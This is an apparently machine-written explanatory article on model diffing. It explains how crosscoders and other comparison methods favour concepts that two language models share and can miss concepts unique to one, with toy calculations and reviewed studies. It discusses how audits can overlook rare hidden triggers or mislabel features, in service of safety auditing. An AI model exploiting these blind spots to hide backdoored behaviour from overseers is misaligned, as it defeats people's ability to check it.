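# How methods for finding what two AI models share can miss what is unique to one

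## What does it mean for two models to share a concept?

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find what one has that the other lacks. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program so that a reviewer can read only those lines. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. They also give the safety argument for it, which is that someone who has already checked one model for dangerous behaviour would like to check only what changed in the next.

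Some tools for comparing two models come from older research on how much two networks have in common, and even some newer tools are biased towards finding what is shared. Such a tool can show a match when only one model has the concept. Whether a given match is an error depends on what it means for a model to have a concept, and people use "unique feature" to mean several different things.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

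A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called the activation, which is a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. One can picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stack the activations for a set of inputs into a matrix with one row per input and one column per number. Most comparisons start from two such matrices, one for each model.

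Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", and they allow for concepts that have no human name. The usual working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model gives each concept its own direction in activation space. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum of directions:

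h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φᵢ is the direction for concept i and αᵢ is the strength of that concept in the current input. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found concepts that models represent with curved surfaces or several interacting directions. A feature, which some papers call a latent, is a direction that a method has learned from activations and that researchers interpret as representing a concept.

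A model may need more directions than it has dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), independently of each other. The network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both features are on and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, this decoder recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. So a linear test can do badly on information that a simple nonlinear decoder recovers almost perfectly.

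The usual tool for pulling such mixtures apart is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The first step turns the activation h into a long list z of feature strengths. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) The second step multiplies each strength by that feature's decoder vector, a column of D, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

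L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Counting the nonzero strengths would be more direct, but a count does not change when a weight moves slightly, so gradient-based training could not use it. Training usually holds every decoder vector at length 1. Without that constraint, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking a strength and lengthening the matching vector. The penalty also weakens features on inputs where they are plainly present. A newer rule, BatchTopK, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs.

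Researchers (or, more often now, another language model) label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Because this label is based only on correlation, researchers test it causally by steering. They add the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and see how the output changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, scale the added vector so that a steering strength of 1 equals the highest value the feature reached in their training data. If steering a supposed "refusal" feature upwards makes the model refuse harmless requests, that is some evidence that the label is right.

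### Why the coordinates of two models do not line up

Two models' activations can't be compared number by number, because the 17th number in one model's activation generally has nothing to do with the 17th number in the other's. A network can store the same information in many different coordinate systems. Most comparisons of language models look at the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. If you rotate everything in that stream and apply the opposite rotation wherever a layer reads from it, the network computes what it did before. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised class of networks, showing that after a typical change of coordinates the two networks carry the same information, but no coordinate of one matches any coordinate of the other. Training starts from random weights, and nothing makes two runs end up with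 the same coordinates.

The effect is large in practice. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) compared about 20,000 words that appear in two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When each word was described by its similarity to the same 300 anchor words in both sets, the average similarity between its two descriptions was 0.86. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found the same pattern in independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. A sparse autoencoder from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than guessing the average every time. After McCann used one batch of shared inputs to fit a single rotation between the two copies,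 the same autoencoder did nearly as well as on its own model.

Coordinates are less arbitrary inside some layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This gives the individual axes a meaning they lack in the residual stream. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that image-recognition networks trained from different random starts agree better when compared along their own neurons than along randomly rotated axes.

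Both the anchors and the fitted rotation require activations from the two models on the same inputs. Matching these activations takes some care because models split text into tokens differently. One model may represent "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter stretch of text until the two stretches match, then pair the activations at the last token of each. On a sample of 1,000 texts, this worked for more than 99 percent.

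The same-inputs rule has an exception. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to translate text embeddings, single vectors that summarise a whole text, from one model's space to another's without paired examples, and *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) describes a similar method that works across types of data. These methods work because the two spaces have nearly the same shape, which is risky to assume when the purpose is to find where they differ.

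Training a dictionary on each model separately and comparing the two lists doesn't help either. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that nothing matches the entries in one dictionary to those in the other. The lists also vary from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of the same model with the same data, changing only the random seed. In one large dictionary, only 30 percent of the features recurred across seeds, so comparing the model with itself in this way would leave 70 percent unmatched. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests the problem is somewhat less serious than that figure implies. It finds that the recurring features carry most of the useful signal, while the others individually matter little and often fall within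 the same small region of activation space, which each run divides up differently. Still, an auditor who treated every unmatched feature as a difference between models would mostly be counting noise from dictionary training.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) defines sharing without using coordinates, for properties that a probe can detect. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. If two models give the same outputs, the properties that linear probes can detect form the same space for both models, and this holds approximately for models that roughly agree. The result assumes that the models behave alike, but an auditor who is diffing models often wants to know whether they do.

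### Three kinds of comparison

The methods in use fall into three families. One is the joint dictionary, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. The main type is the crosscoder, which has one shared list of features and gives each feature a separate decoder vector for each model. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives an example of a successful match, in which a single dictionary entry responds to the word "free" in four language models that each split text differently.

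A similarity score reduces the two models' activation matrices to one number. The score's designer must choose which changes to the activations it will ignore, such as rotations or all invertible linear maps. Stitching trains a small map from one model's activations to the other's, feeds the map's output into the second model's later layers, and checks how well the second model still performs.

All three are good at finding matches, which is what many scientific questions require, such as whether different networks arrive at the same solutions. An auditor, however, already knows that two capable language models will both represent French, arithmetic and the colour red, and needs to find the few things that only the new model has, because they could carry an unexamined risk. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), written for general readers, compares the crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary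 that has to give a translation for every word. It translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor who checks only the new entries misses one that needed checking.

### Four meanings of "unique to one model"

A direction for a concept in model A can have *no linear counterpart* in model B, meaning that no linear map carries it to a direction in B that represents the same concept. B may still represent the concept in another way, such as a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read. This is the only kind of uniqueness that Jiralerspong and Bricken claim for their features. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they warn that a Qwen-exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party does not imply that Llama is unaware of the concept, only that Llama lacks a "direct linear analogue"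 of the direction. Anthropic's summary says that the feature is "absent" from the American models, which a reader could easily take as a much stronger claim.

Two models can have *the same direction, active in different contexts*. This is most likely after fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for some narrower purpose. A direction that used to be active on apologies in letters might now be active on any request for medical advice. A search for directions exclusive to one model finds none, because both models have the same directions, yet the models behave differently. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for such cases by running a dictionary from the original model on the fine-tuned one and noting which features are active in one and inactive in the other on the same prompt.

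A probe may read a property equally well from two models even though the property affects the output of only one. To find out whether a model uses the property, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the property is unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

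Model B *lacks a concept altogether* if no decoder applied to its activations can predict the concept better than a guess that ignores them. This is what most people would mean by "unique", and it is the hardest case to establish because it is a claim about every possible decoder. A failed linear probe is not enough to establish it, as the example of two features in one number shows.

If model B lacks a concept, it also lacks a linear counterpart for it, but B may lack a linear counterpart and still have the concept in another form. Barez and colleagues define model diffing broadly, to include differences in how two models use the features they share. Most of the dictionary methods look more narrowly for directions that are exclusive to one model. Such a method can correctly label a direction "shared" and still mislead an auditor who cares about what the model does with it.

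### Two ways to be wrong

A false match is a report that two models share something when only one has it or they hold it in different forms. A false difference is a report that something is unique to one model when both have it. Whether a report is an error depends on what "unique" means. Suppose a method flags a direction in model A that has no linear counterpart in model B, but B holds the same concept nonlinearly. The report is correct if "unique" refers to directions, but it is a false difference if "unique" refers to concepts.

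Once we define what it means for two models to share a concept, we can score a method by counting concepts. In a hypothetical example, model A has 100 concepts and model B has 90 of them.

| | Method reports "unique to A" | Method reports "shared" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has the concept | 6 (correct) | 4 (false matches) | 10 |
| Both models have the concept | 6 (false differences) | 84 (correct) | 90 |
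| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of truly unique concepts that the method finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of truly shared concepts that the method wrongly calls unique, here 6 out of 90, or about 7 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of concepts called unique that are actually shared, here 6 out of 12, or 50 percent. It is much higher than the false-positive rate because shared concepts are far more common than unique ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken use "false positive rate" to mean the fraction of features labelled exclusive that turn out to match a shared concept, which is closer to the false discovery rate.

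Neither recall nor the false-positive rate alone is enough to judge a method, because one that called all 100 concepts unique would have perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100 percent. For two real models, nobody knows how many concepts are unique and how many are shared, so researchers can measure recall only where they created the difference themselves, either in synthetic activations or by planting it in a model.

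### A toy pair of models

A very small synthetic case is enough to see how several methods go wrong. Imagine two models, A and B, with nine concepts in common. On any input the nine have strengths c₁ to c₉, the same in both models. Across inputs the strengths vary independently of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Model A also has a tenth concept with strength c₁₀, independent of the other nine, with mean 0 and variance v. Each model stores each of its concepts along a direction of length 1, at right angles to all its others:

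A's activation = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c₉u₉ + c₁₀u₁₀

B's activation = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₉w₉

The u directions need not line up with the w directions. There is no superposition here, so overlapping features cannot explain a method's mistakes. Because the tenth concept is independent of the rest, B's activations contain no information about it, linear or otherwise. (Real concepts are correlated, so something in B could partly stand in for what B lacks.) The tenth concept is therefore unique to A in the strongest of the four senses, and any method that reports A and B as fully matched has made a false match.

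At v = 1, the extra concept is as prominent as any other and accounts for a tenth of the variance in A's activations. At v = 0.1, it accounts for about 1.1 percent. A concept can have low variance because it is faint or because it is rare, so variance is a poor guide to importance. For example, a hidden trigger that switches on at strength 1 for one input in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001, whatever the model does when the trigger is on.

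## Why does a dictionary trained on two models favour what they have in common?

A crosscoder learns a single list of features for two models. When the list is too short to cover everything the models represent, training tends to drop concepts that only one model has, because a feature that both models use reduces the reconstruction error for both. An auditor who reads the list finds mostly shared features and can't tell from it which concepts are missing.

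### One list of features, two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to follow features across the layers of one model, then applied the same design to pairs of models. For a given piece of input, call model A's activation a and model B's activation b. The crosscoder multiplies each activation by its own encoder matrix, adds the two results and a constant, and applies ReLU:

f = ReLU(Wᴬa + Wᴮb + e)

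The result f is one list of feature strengths for both models. A feature for apologies, say, has a single strength on this input, and the number does not record which model's activation it came from. Each model's decoder then builds a reconstruction from the same list:

â = f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + f₃d₃ᴬ + … + gᴬ

b̂ = f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + f₃d₃ᴮ + … + gᴮ

Here dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are feature i's decoder vectors in the two models, and gᴬ and gᴮ are constants. If dᵢᴮ has length zero, feature i adds nothing to the reconstruction of B and is exclusive to A. Training makes the following loss small on average over many inputs:

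L = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the summed lengths of its two decoder vectors. Because the lengths are part of the penalty, training doesn't have to hold them at 1, and they can differ between the models.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it pushes a small remnant in one model toward zero much more strongly than it would if it treated the two vectors as one long vector, with length √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²). Suppose a feature has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. The part in B adds 0.1 to the summed lengths but only 0.005 to the joint length. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features appear with the summed version and not with the joint one. Using the joint length would also reduce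 the penalty on shared features, since a feature of length 1 in both models has a joint length of 1.41 but a summed length of 2.

Once training is over, researchers sort the features by relative decoder norm:

R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of R near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both models. A value near 1 means it contributes almost only to A, and a value near 0 almost only to B. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and of the base model it was built from. The values of R fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared.

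The groups are not always clear, and the cut-offs between them vary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive if R is above 0.95 or below 0.05, while Jiralerspong and Bricken use 0.8 and 0.2 in their synthetic tests. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, R averaged 0.89 for the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama and 0.17 for the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen. Most of these features would not count as exclusive under the stricter cut-offs.

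### What a slot is worth

Nothing in the loss mentions R, and the penalty is even-handed in one respect. Suppose a concept has strength c on some input and lies at right angles to everything else the models represent. If only A has the concept, a feature for it with a decoder vector of length 1 contributes (c − f)² + λf to the loss. The best strength is f = c − λ/2, provided c is larger than λ/2, and compared with having no such feature the loss falls by

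(c − λ/2)²

If both models have the concept at strength c, the error and the penalty both double. The best strength is the same as before, and the loss falls by

2(c − λ/2)²

Representing a concept lowers the loss whenever c exceeds λ/2, whether one model has the concept or both do. A crosscoder with enough slots would therefore apply the same threshold to exclusive concepts as to shared ones. When there are too few slots, the loss is lowest if they go to the concepts that reduce it most, and a shared concept reduces it twice as much as an exclusive one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues make this argument in words, saying that the shared feature has twice the penalty and twice the benefit, so it has twice the net benefit. At equal strength, an exclusive concept has to be active on twice as many inputs as a shared one to reduce the loss by the same amount.

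### The same preference under BatchTopK

Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, partly because the penalty can make shared concepts look exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give each feature a score on each input:

score = fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Minder and colleagues score each feature on each input by the total length of what it adds to the two reconstructions. From a batch of n inputs, they keep the strengths with the n × k highest scores and set the rest to zero, with k = 100 in their main experiments. If two features have the same strength f and decoder vectors of length 1, the shared one scores 2f and the exclusive one scores f. In an example they give, a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes precedence over a feature that lowers the loss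 by 1.0 in one model and does nothing for the other.

The dictionary has a limited number of slots, and BatchTopK also limits how many features can be active at once, to an average of k per input. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this second limit hides the effects of narrow fine-tuning (fine-tuning on one small topic). The resulting changes are rare and weak, so shared features take up the active places and the features for the changes are seldom selected.

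The finished crosscoder also favours shared features, although it compares each feature's score with a fixed threshold instead of ranking the scores. A shared feature passes if it adds half the threshold length to each model's reconstruction, whereas an exclusive feature has to add the full length to one.

Minder and colleagues tested one possible remedy, ranking the features separately for each model, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. This produced more features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but the number that passed their tests for being specific to it did not increase. The preference for shared features seems to have some value, because it makes the crosscoder less likely to represent a shared concept twice, once for each model.

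### Nine features for ten concepts

The models in the toy pair share nine concepts, and only A has a tenth, with variance v. Suppose a crosscoder for this pair has only nine features. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the sparsity rule and allow negative strengths.

The activations of A have total variance 9 + v and those of B have 9, for a combined 18 + v. A feature for a shared concept accounts for 2 units of this, one in each model, and a feature for the tenth concept accounts for v. If v is below 2, the best nine features represent the nine shared concepts, and no blend of concepts does better. The crosscoder then explains 18/(18 + v) of the variance.

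| Variance of the tenth concept | Explained in both models together | Explained in A | Explained in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 0.001 (the rare trigger) | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% |

All nine features have a relative decoder norm of 0.5, so the crosscoder wrongly shows the two models as fully matched. The usual quality measure, variance explained, barely reveals the error. Real crosscoders leave much more variance unexplained than this one does. The BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained explained about 88 percent, and the one that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen about 82 percent. A missing concept that accounts for 1 percent would be hard to notice in the unexplained remainder. Measuring each model separately helps a little, since the whole shortfall here is in A, but in real models both reconstructions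 fall short.

The case v = 1.5 separates the effect of joint training from the effect of a small dictionary. A nine-feature autoencoder trained on A alone would keep the tenth concept, which accounts for 1.5 units, and drop one of the others, which account for 1 unit each. The crosscoder drops the tenth concept and keeps the others, because each of the others accounts for 2 units in the joint loss. In this idealised setting, a crosscoder with ten features would give the tenth concept its own feature, with a relative decoder norm of 1.

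### What happens in synthetic tests

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic activations, for which they had set the number of concepts. They measured each feature's density, the share of inputs on which it is active. In a run with 450 concepts (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and 4,096 dictionary slots, shared and exclusive features did not differ in density. In a run with 700 concepts (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and only 1,024 slots, the exclusive features were denser.

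Even the smaller dictionary had more slots than there were concepts, but a trained dictionary doesn't use every slot for a new concept. Some features never become active, and others duplicate or divide a concept that already has a feature. The pressure therefore seems to start before the slots run out, somewhere between one and a half and about nine slots per concept. The two runs differ in both the number of concepts and the number of slots, so they can't locate the point more precisely.

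Density is also only an indirect sign that a crosscoder is missing something, and these results were presented as preliminary. Jiralerspong and Bricken counted the missed concepts directly, using synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. They compared a standard crosscoder with one that reserves slots for each model. The standard crosscoder recovered fewer of the exclusive concepts, particularly when it had fewer slots than there were concepts, and it learned them later in training than the shared ones.

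### Why the exclusive features that survive are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive features were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

Their explanation is that an exclusive feature has to carry more information to be worth a slot in the dictionary, so it ends up covering several concepts. How much combining concepts helps depends on how their directions overlap. Suppose A alone has three concepts, each active at strength 1 on a fraction p of inputs and never together. If we ignore the penalty, a feature devoted to one of them lowers the average error by p. If the three directions are at right angles, a single feature pointing midway between them also lowers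 the error by p, so combining them gains nothing. If each pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the midway feature lowers the error by 2p, as much as a feature for an equally common shared concept does. The combined feature is also active three times as often as each concept it covers.

Such a feature doesn't help an auditor much. The texts that activate it most strongly have no single theme, so they don't suggest a clear label. Steering doesn't separate the concepts either, because it strengthens all of them at once. A dangerous concept could be in the mixture without appearing in the label. Lindsey and colleagues had already found that most of the exclusive features in their Claude 3 Sonnet comparison were not immediately interpretable.

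Some direct evidence supports this explanation. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a small group of features for shared material, the exclusive features became less dense and easier to interpret, as one would expect if crowding had caused the problem.

Crowding is probably not the only cause. Minder and colleagues also found that in Gemma, exclusive features were often active more frequently than shared ones, but those exclusive to the chat model in their BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. About 40 percent of them responded mainly to the formatting tokens that separate the turns of a chat. These tokens occur in every conversation, so a feature for them would be active frequently however many slots were free.

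Another comparison fits the crowding account less well. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, with a conventional model that uses all of them. The mixture-of-experts model's exclusive features were denser than the shared ones, but the conventional model's exclusive features were sparser. Crowding alone should have made both groups denser. The test isn't clean, because this crosscoder also had features set aside for shared material, which may have reduced the crowding.

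Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two real models, but in their synthetic runs the numbers followed the true proportions. They suspect that some of the real "exclusive" features come from subtle differences in when the two models use a concept, rather than from a concept that one model lacks.

### Would a larger dictionary help?

The penalty favours shared features only when the dictionary has too few slots for everything the models represent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe this is true of real comparisons, because even their largest sparse autoencoders fall far short of covering everything a model represents. This is a judgement, since nobody knows how many concepts a large model has, but it seems reasonable given how much variance the dictionaries leave unexplained.

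Two crosscoders for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, both trained with the sparsity penalty, offer a rough check on this argument. In the one with 16,384 features, 265 (1.6 percent) looked exclusive to the chat model. In the one with 73,728 features, 3,176 (4.3 percent) did. As expected, the larger dictionary had a larger share of apparent differences. Minder and colleagues, who analysed both, say the smaller crosscoder's size may explain its lower count. They also point out that the team that trained it left out the chat formatting that many of these features respond to. The sparsity penalty inflates both counts, so neither is a reliable measure of how many real differences there are.

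Adding slots should therefore help, but the new slots won't necessarily go to the missing concepts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks trained on logic puzzles, where the task limits the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew from half to sixteen times the network's width, the number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. If the penalty was weak, the number kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into spurious finer ones.

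Curved concepts can use up slots in a similar way. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers an autoencoder that reconstructs points on a circle. The autoencoder can lower its loss by adding features that each cover a shorter arc, possibly in place of rarer features elsewhere. Both results concern single models. The problem could be worse in a crosscoder, because splitting a shared concept lowers the error in both models. One more split may then reduce the total error more than the first feature for a concept that only one model has.

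A larger dictionary also does not change the BatchTopK limit. If k is too small for the number of concepts active on a typical input, a weak exclusive feature is still dropped in favour of shared ones, even when it has its own slot. Raising k would ease this, but it would make the description of each input less sparse and so less readable. Similarly, under the sparsity penalty, a concept whose strength never exceeds λ/2 gets no feature, however many slots are free and whether one model has it or both.

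## When is a feature labelled "shared" not the same concept in both models?

A crosscoder can make a false match even when it has room for every concept. A feature's two decoder vectors may represent different concepts, or a concept that only one model has. The relative decoder norm can still be near 0.5, as it would be for a true match.

### One strength from two encoders

A feature's strength depends on the sum of the two encoders' contributions and a constant. Suppose the constant is −0.6. The strength is 0.4 if both models represent the concept and each encoder contributes 0.5, but it is also 0.4 if A's encoder contributes 1 and B's contributes nothing. Averaging the two contributions instead of adding them would only change the scale.

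The relative decoder norm doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only how much a feature adds to each reconstruction. B's decoder vector can be long even when B's encoder contributes nothing, if the feature's strength computed from A helps predict part of B's activation.

Running one encoder at a time gives more information, but the result can be misleading. In the first case, either encoder alone gives 0.5 − 0.6, which is negative, so the feature stays off even though both models have the concept.

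### Translation and concept consistency

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two properties that researchers often group together as "alignment". Let zᴬ be the list of feature strengths that A's encoder alone produces for an input, and zᴮ the list that B's encoder alone produces for the same input.

- *Translation* holds if B's decoder turns zᴬ into B's activation.
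- *Concept consistency* holds if zᴬ and zᴮ are the same list, entry by entry.

If each dictionary reconstructs its own model accurately, consistency implies translation, because B's decoder gives the same output for the same list. But translation can be perfect without consistency. Suppose B's decoder has copies of one feature in slots 12 and 40, and A's encoder uses slot 12 while B's uses slot 40. B's decoder then gives the same output for both lists, even though they differ in which slot is active.

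Dhimoila and colleagues measured both properties on three vision models (ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP). To score consistency, they trained a classifier to recognise image categories from a few of one model's features, then applied it unchanged to another model's features. They averaged its accuracy with the results of two tests of whether the effect of deleting features carries over.

| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
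|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, joint code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE (any one model's code must rebuild all the models) | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Coupled SAE (their own method) | 0.732 | 0.795 |

With the joint code, both models have the same list, so any classifier transfers. The crosscoder's 0.794 therefore mostly reflects how well the classifier works in the first place and is not evidence of a match. The 0.000 is partly due to a scoring rule that sets the deletion results to zero when the classifier's accuracy falls below about 0.1, but an average of 0.000 still requires the accuracy to be close to zero.

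This means that a good score on the joint code can't show that the crosscoder's matches are true. The matches aren't necessarily false, though, since the crosscoder's training never required either encoder to work alone.

The Coupled SAE gives each model its own sparse autoencoder and penalises both translation errors and differences between the two lists. Both penalties are needed. In the vision models, penalising translation errors alone gave scores of 0.728 for translation and 0.217 for consistency, while penalising differences between the lists alone gave 0.140 and 0.602. The pattern was similar for the language models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The version in the table used matched inputs for only 1 percent of its data. For the rest, it matched the overall distributions of activations and feature strengths, a method that produced no consistency when used alone.

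Dhimoila and colleagues also asked eight volunteers to judge matches by eye. Each volunteer saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then chose between the images for its supposed counterpart in another model and those for a random feature. For features on which the classifier transferred with over 90 percent accuracy, the volunteers chose the counterpart 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for dictionaries trained without coupling. Transfer accuracy tracks human judgement, but the volunteers still missed about a third of the best-scoring matches.

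### Do the penalties erase private concepts?

A method that rewards agreement between models might produce agreement that isn't real. To check, Dhimoila and colleagues generated activations for two imaginary models with 32 concepts each, four of them active on any input. The models shared all 32 concepts, 8 of them, or none. The dictionaries had enough slots for every concept, so concepts didn't have to compete for space. A feature counted as recovering a concept if their strengths correlated at 0.8 or higher, and a shared concept counted as matched only if both models had it in the same slot.

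Without coupling, the dictionaries explained at least 98 percent of the variance and recovered every private concept, but they matched only 2.5 percent of the shared ones. The translation penalty changed this:

| Concepts in common | Variance explained | Private concepts recovered | Shared concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | 97.8% | – | 97.5% |
| 8 of 32 | 84.7% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| 0 of 32 | 98.1% | 100% | – |

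Almost all the private concepts survived. The reconstruction became much worse only when the models had both shared and private concepts, which is the situation an auditor normally faces. It fell further, to 80.9 percent, with all the penalties together.

The experiment also included a statistical test that could be used on real models, because it doesn't need a list of true concepts. The test measures the correlation between the two models' strengths in one slot, then shuffles the pairing of inputs 10,000 times to measure how large a correlation arises by chance. It labels the slot shared if the real correlation is larger. With the translation penalty and no concepts in common, the test labelled no slots shared. With 8 concepts in common, it labelled almost eight true matches as shared, along with an average of 1.8 slots that did not hold the same concept in both models.

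The test did far worse on uncoupled dictionaries for models with all 32 concepts in common. It incorrectly labelled about 26 slots as shared when they held no common concept. A likely reason is that exactly four concepts are active at a time, so when one is active, each of the others is slightly less likely to be. By this reasoning, any two concepts have a correlation of about −0.02, which is small but detectable in 20,000 test inputs. A significant correlation shows that two features are related, but not that they represent the same concept.

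Matched features may also differ in their effects. Dhimoila and colleagues moved one model's activation along a shared concept's true direction and translated the change into the other model. With all the penalties on, at least 95 percent of shared concepts were matched, but the translated change had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the concept's direction in the second model. The private concepts in this experiment were independent of everything else, which makes them easier to keep apart than real ones.

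### Two concepts in one feature

A block-sparse dictionary can represent concepts that need more than one direction, such as days of the week arranged around a circle. It gives each concept a block, which is a small group of directions, each with its own strength. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built a crosscoder out of blocks and tested it on synthetic data with 64 shared concepts, 32 exclusive to model A and 32 exclusive to model B.

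The crosscoder often put an A-only concept and a B-only concept in the same block. If a block has three strengths, A's decoder can use the first for the A-only concept while B's decoder uses the other two for the B-only concept. The concepts remain independent, but the block looks shared because it contributes to both reconstructions. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer.

Jerpelea and Ananthram argue that an ordinary crosscoder avoids this problem. Each of its features has a single strength for both models, so two concepts could share a feature only if they always occurred together at the same strength. Their argument holds if the reconstruction has to be exact, but a crowded dictionary reconstructs only approximately.

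Suppose A has a concept with strength x, and B has a different concept with strength y. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The best single feature has equally long decoder vectors in the two models and explains 1 + ρ of the 2 units of variance. At ρ = 0, this is no better than a feature for one of the concepts alone, but at ρ = 0.9, it explains 95 percent. Replacing it with two exclusive features would then take up another slot and explain only 0.1 units more. Using that slot for a shared concept that has no feature yet would explain 2 units more, so it is better to keep the merged feature. Its relative decoder norm is 0.5, so it is labelled "shared" even though the two concepts differ.

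For example, A might have a feature for requests for dangerous information, and B one for refusals. In most text the two occur together, so one "shared" feature could cover both. But when a model complies with a dangerous request, there is a request without a refusal, and this is the case an auditor most wants to see.

### Does a near-zero cosine reveal a false match?

Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a conventional one and found that a standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though each feature's two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder "overestimates shared structure" when the models' activations differ substantially.

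The conclusion may be right, but the cosines don't support it. Chaudhari and colleagues trained the two models separately from scratch, so the models' coordinates are unrelated, and even a true match would normally have a cosine near zero. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. Comparing cosines makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned version starts with the original's coordinates. For separately trained models, one would first have to fit a rotation between them, as McCann did for the copies of Pythia, before comparing directions.

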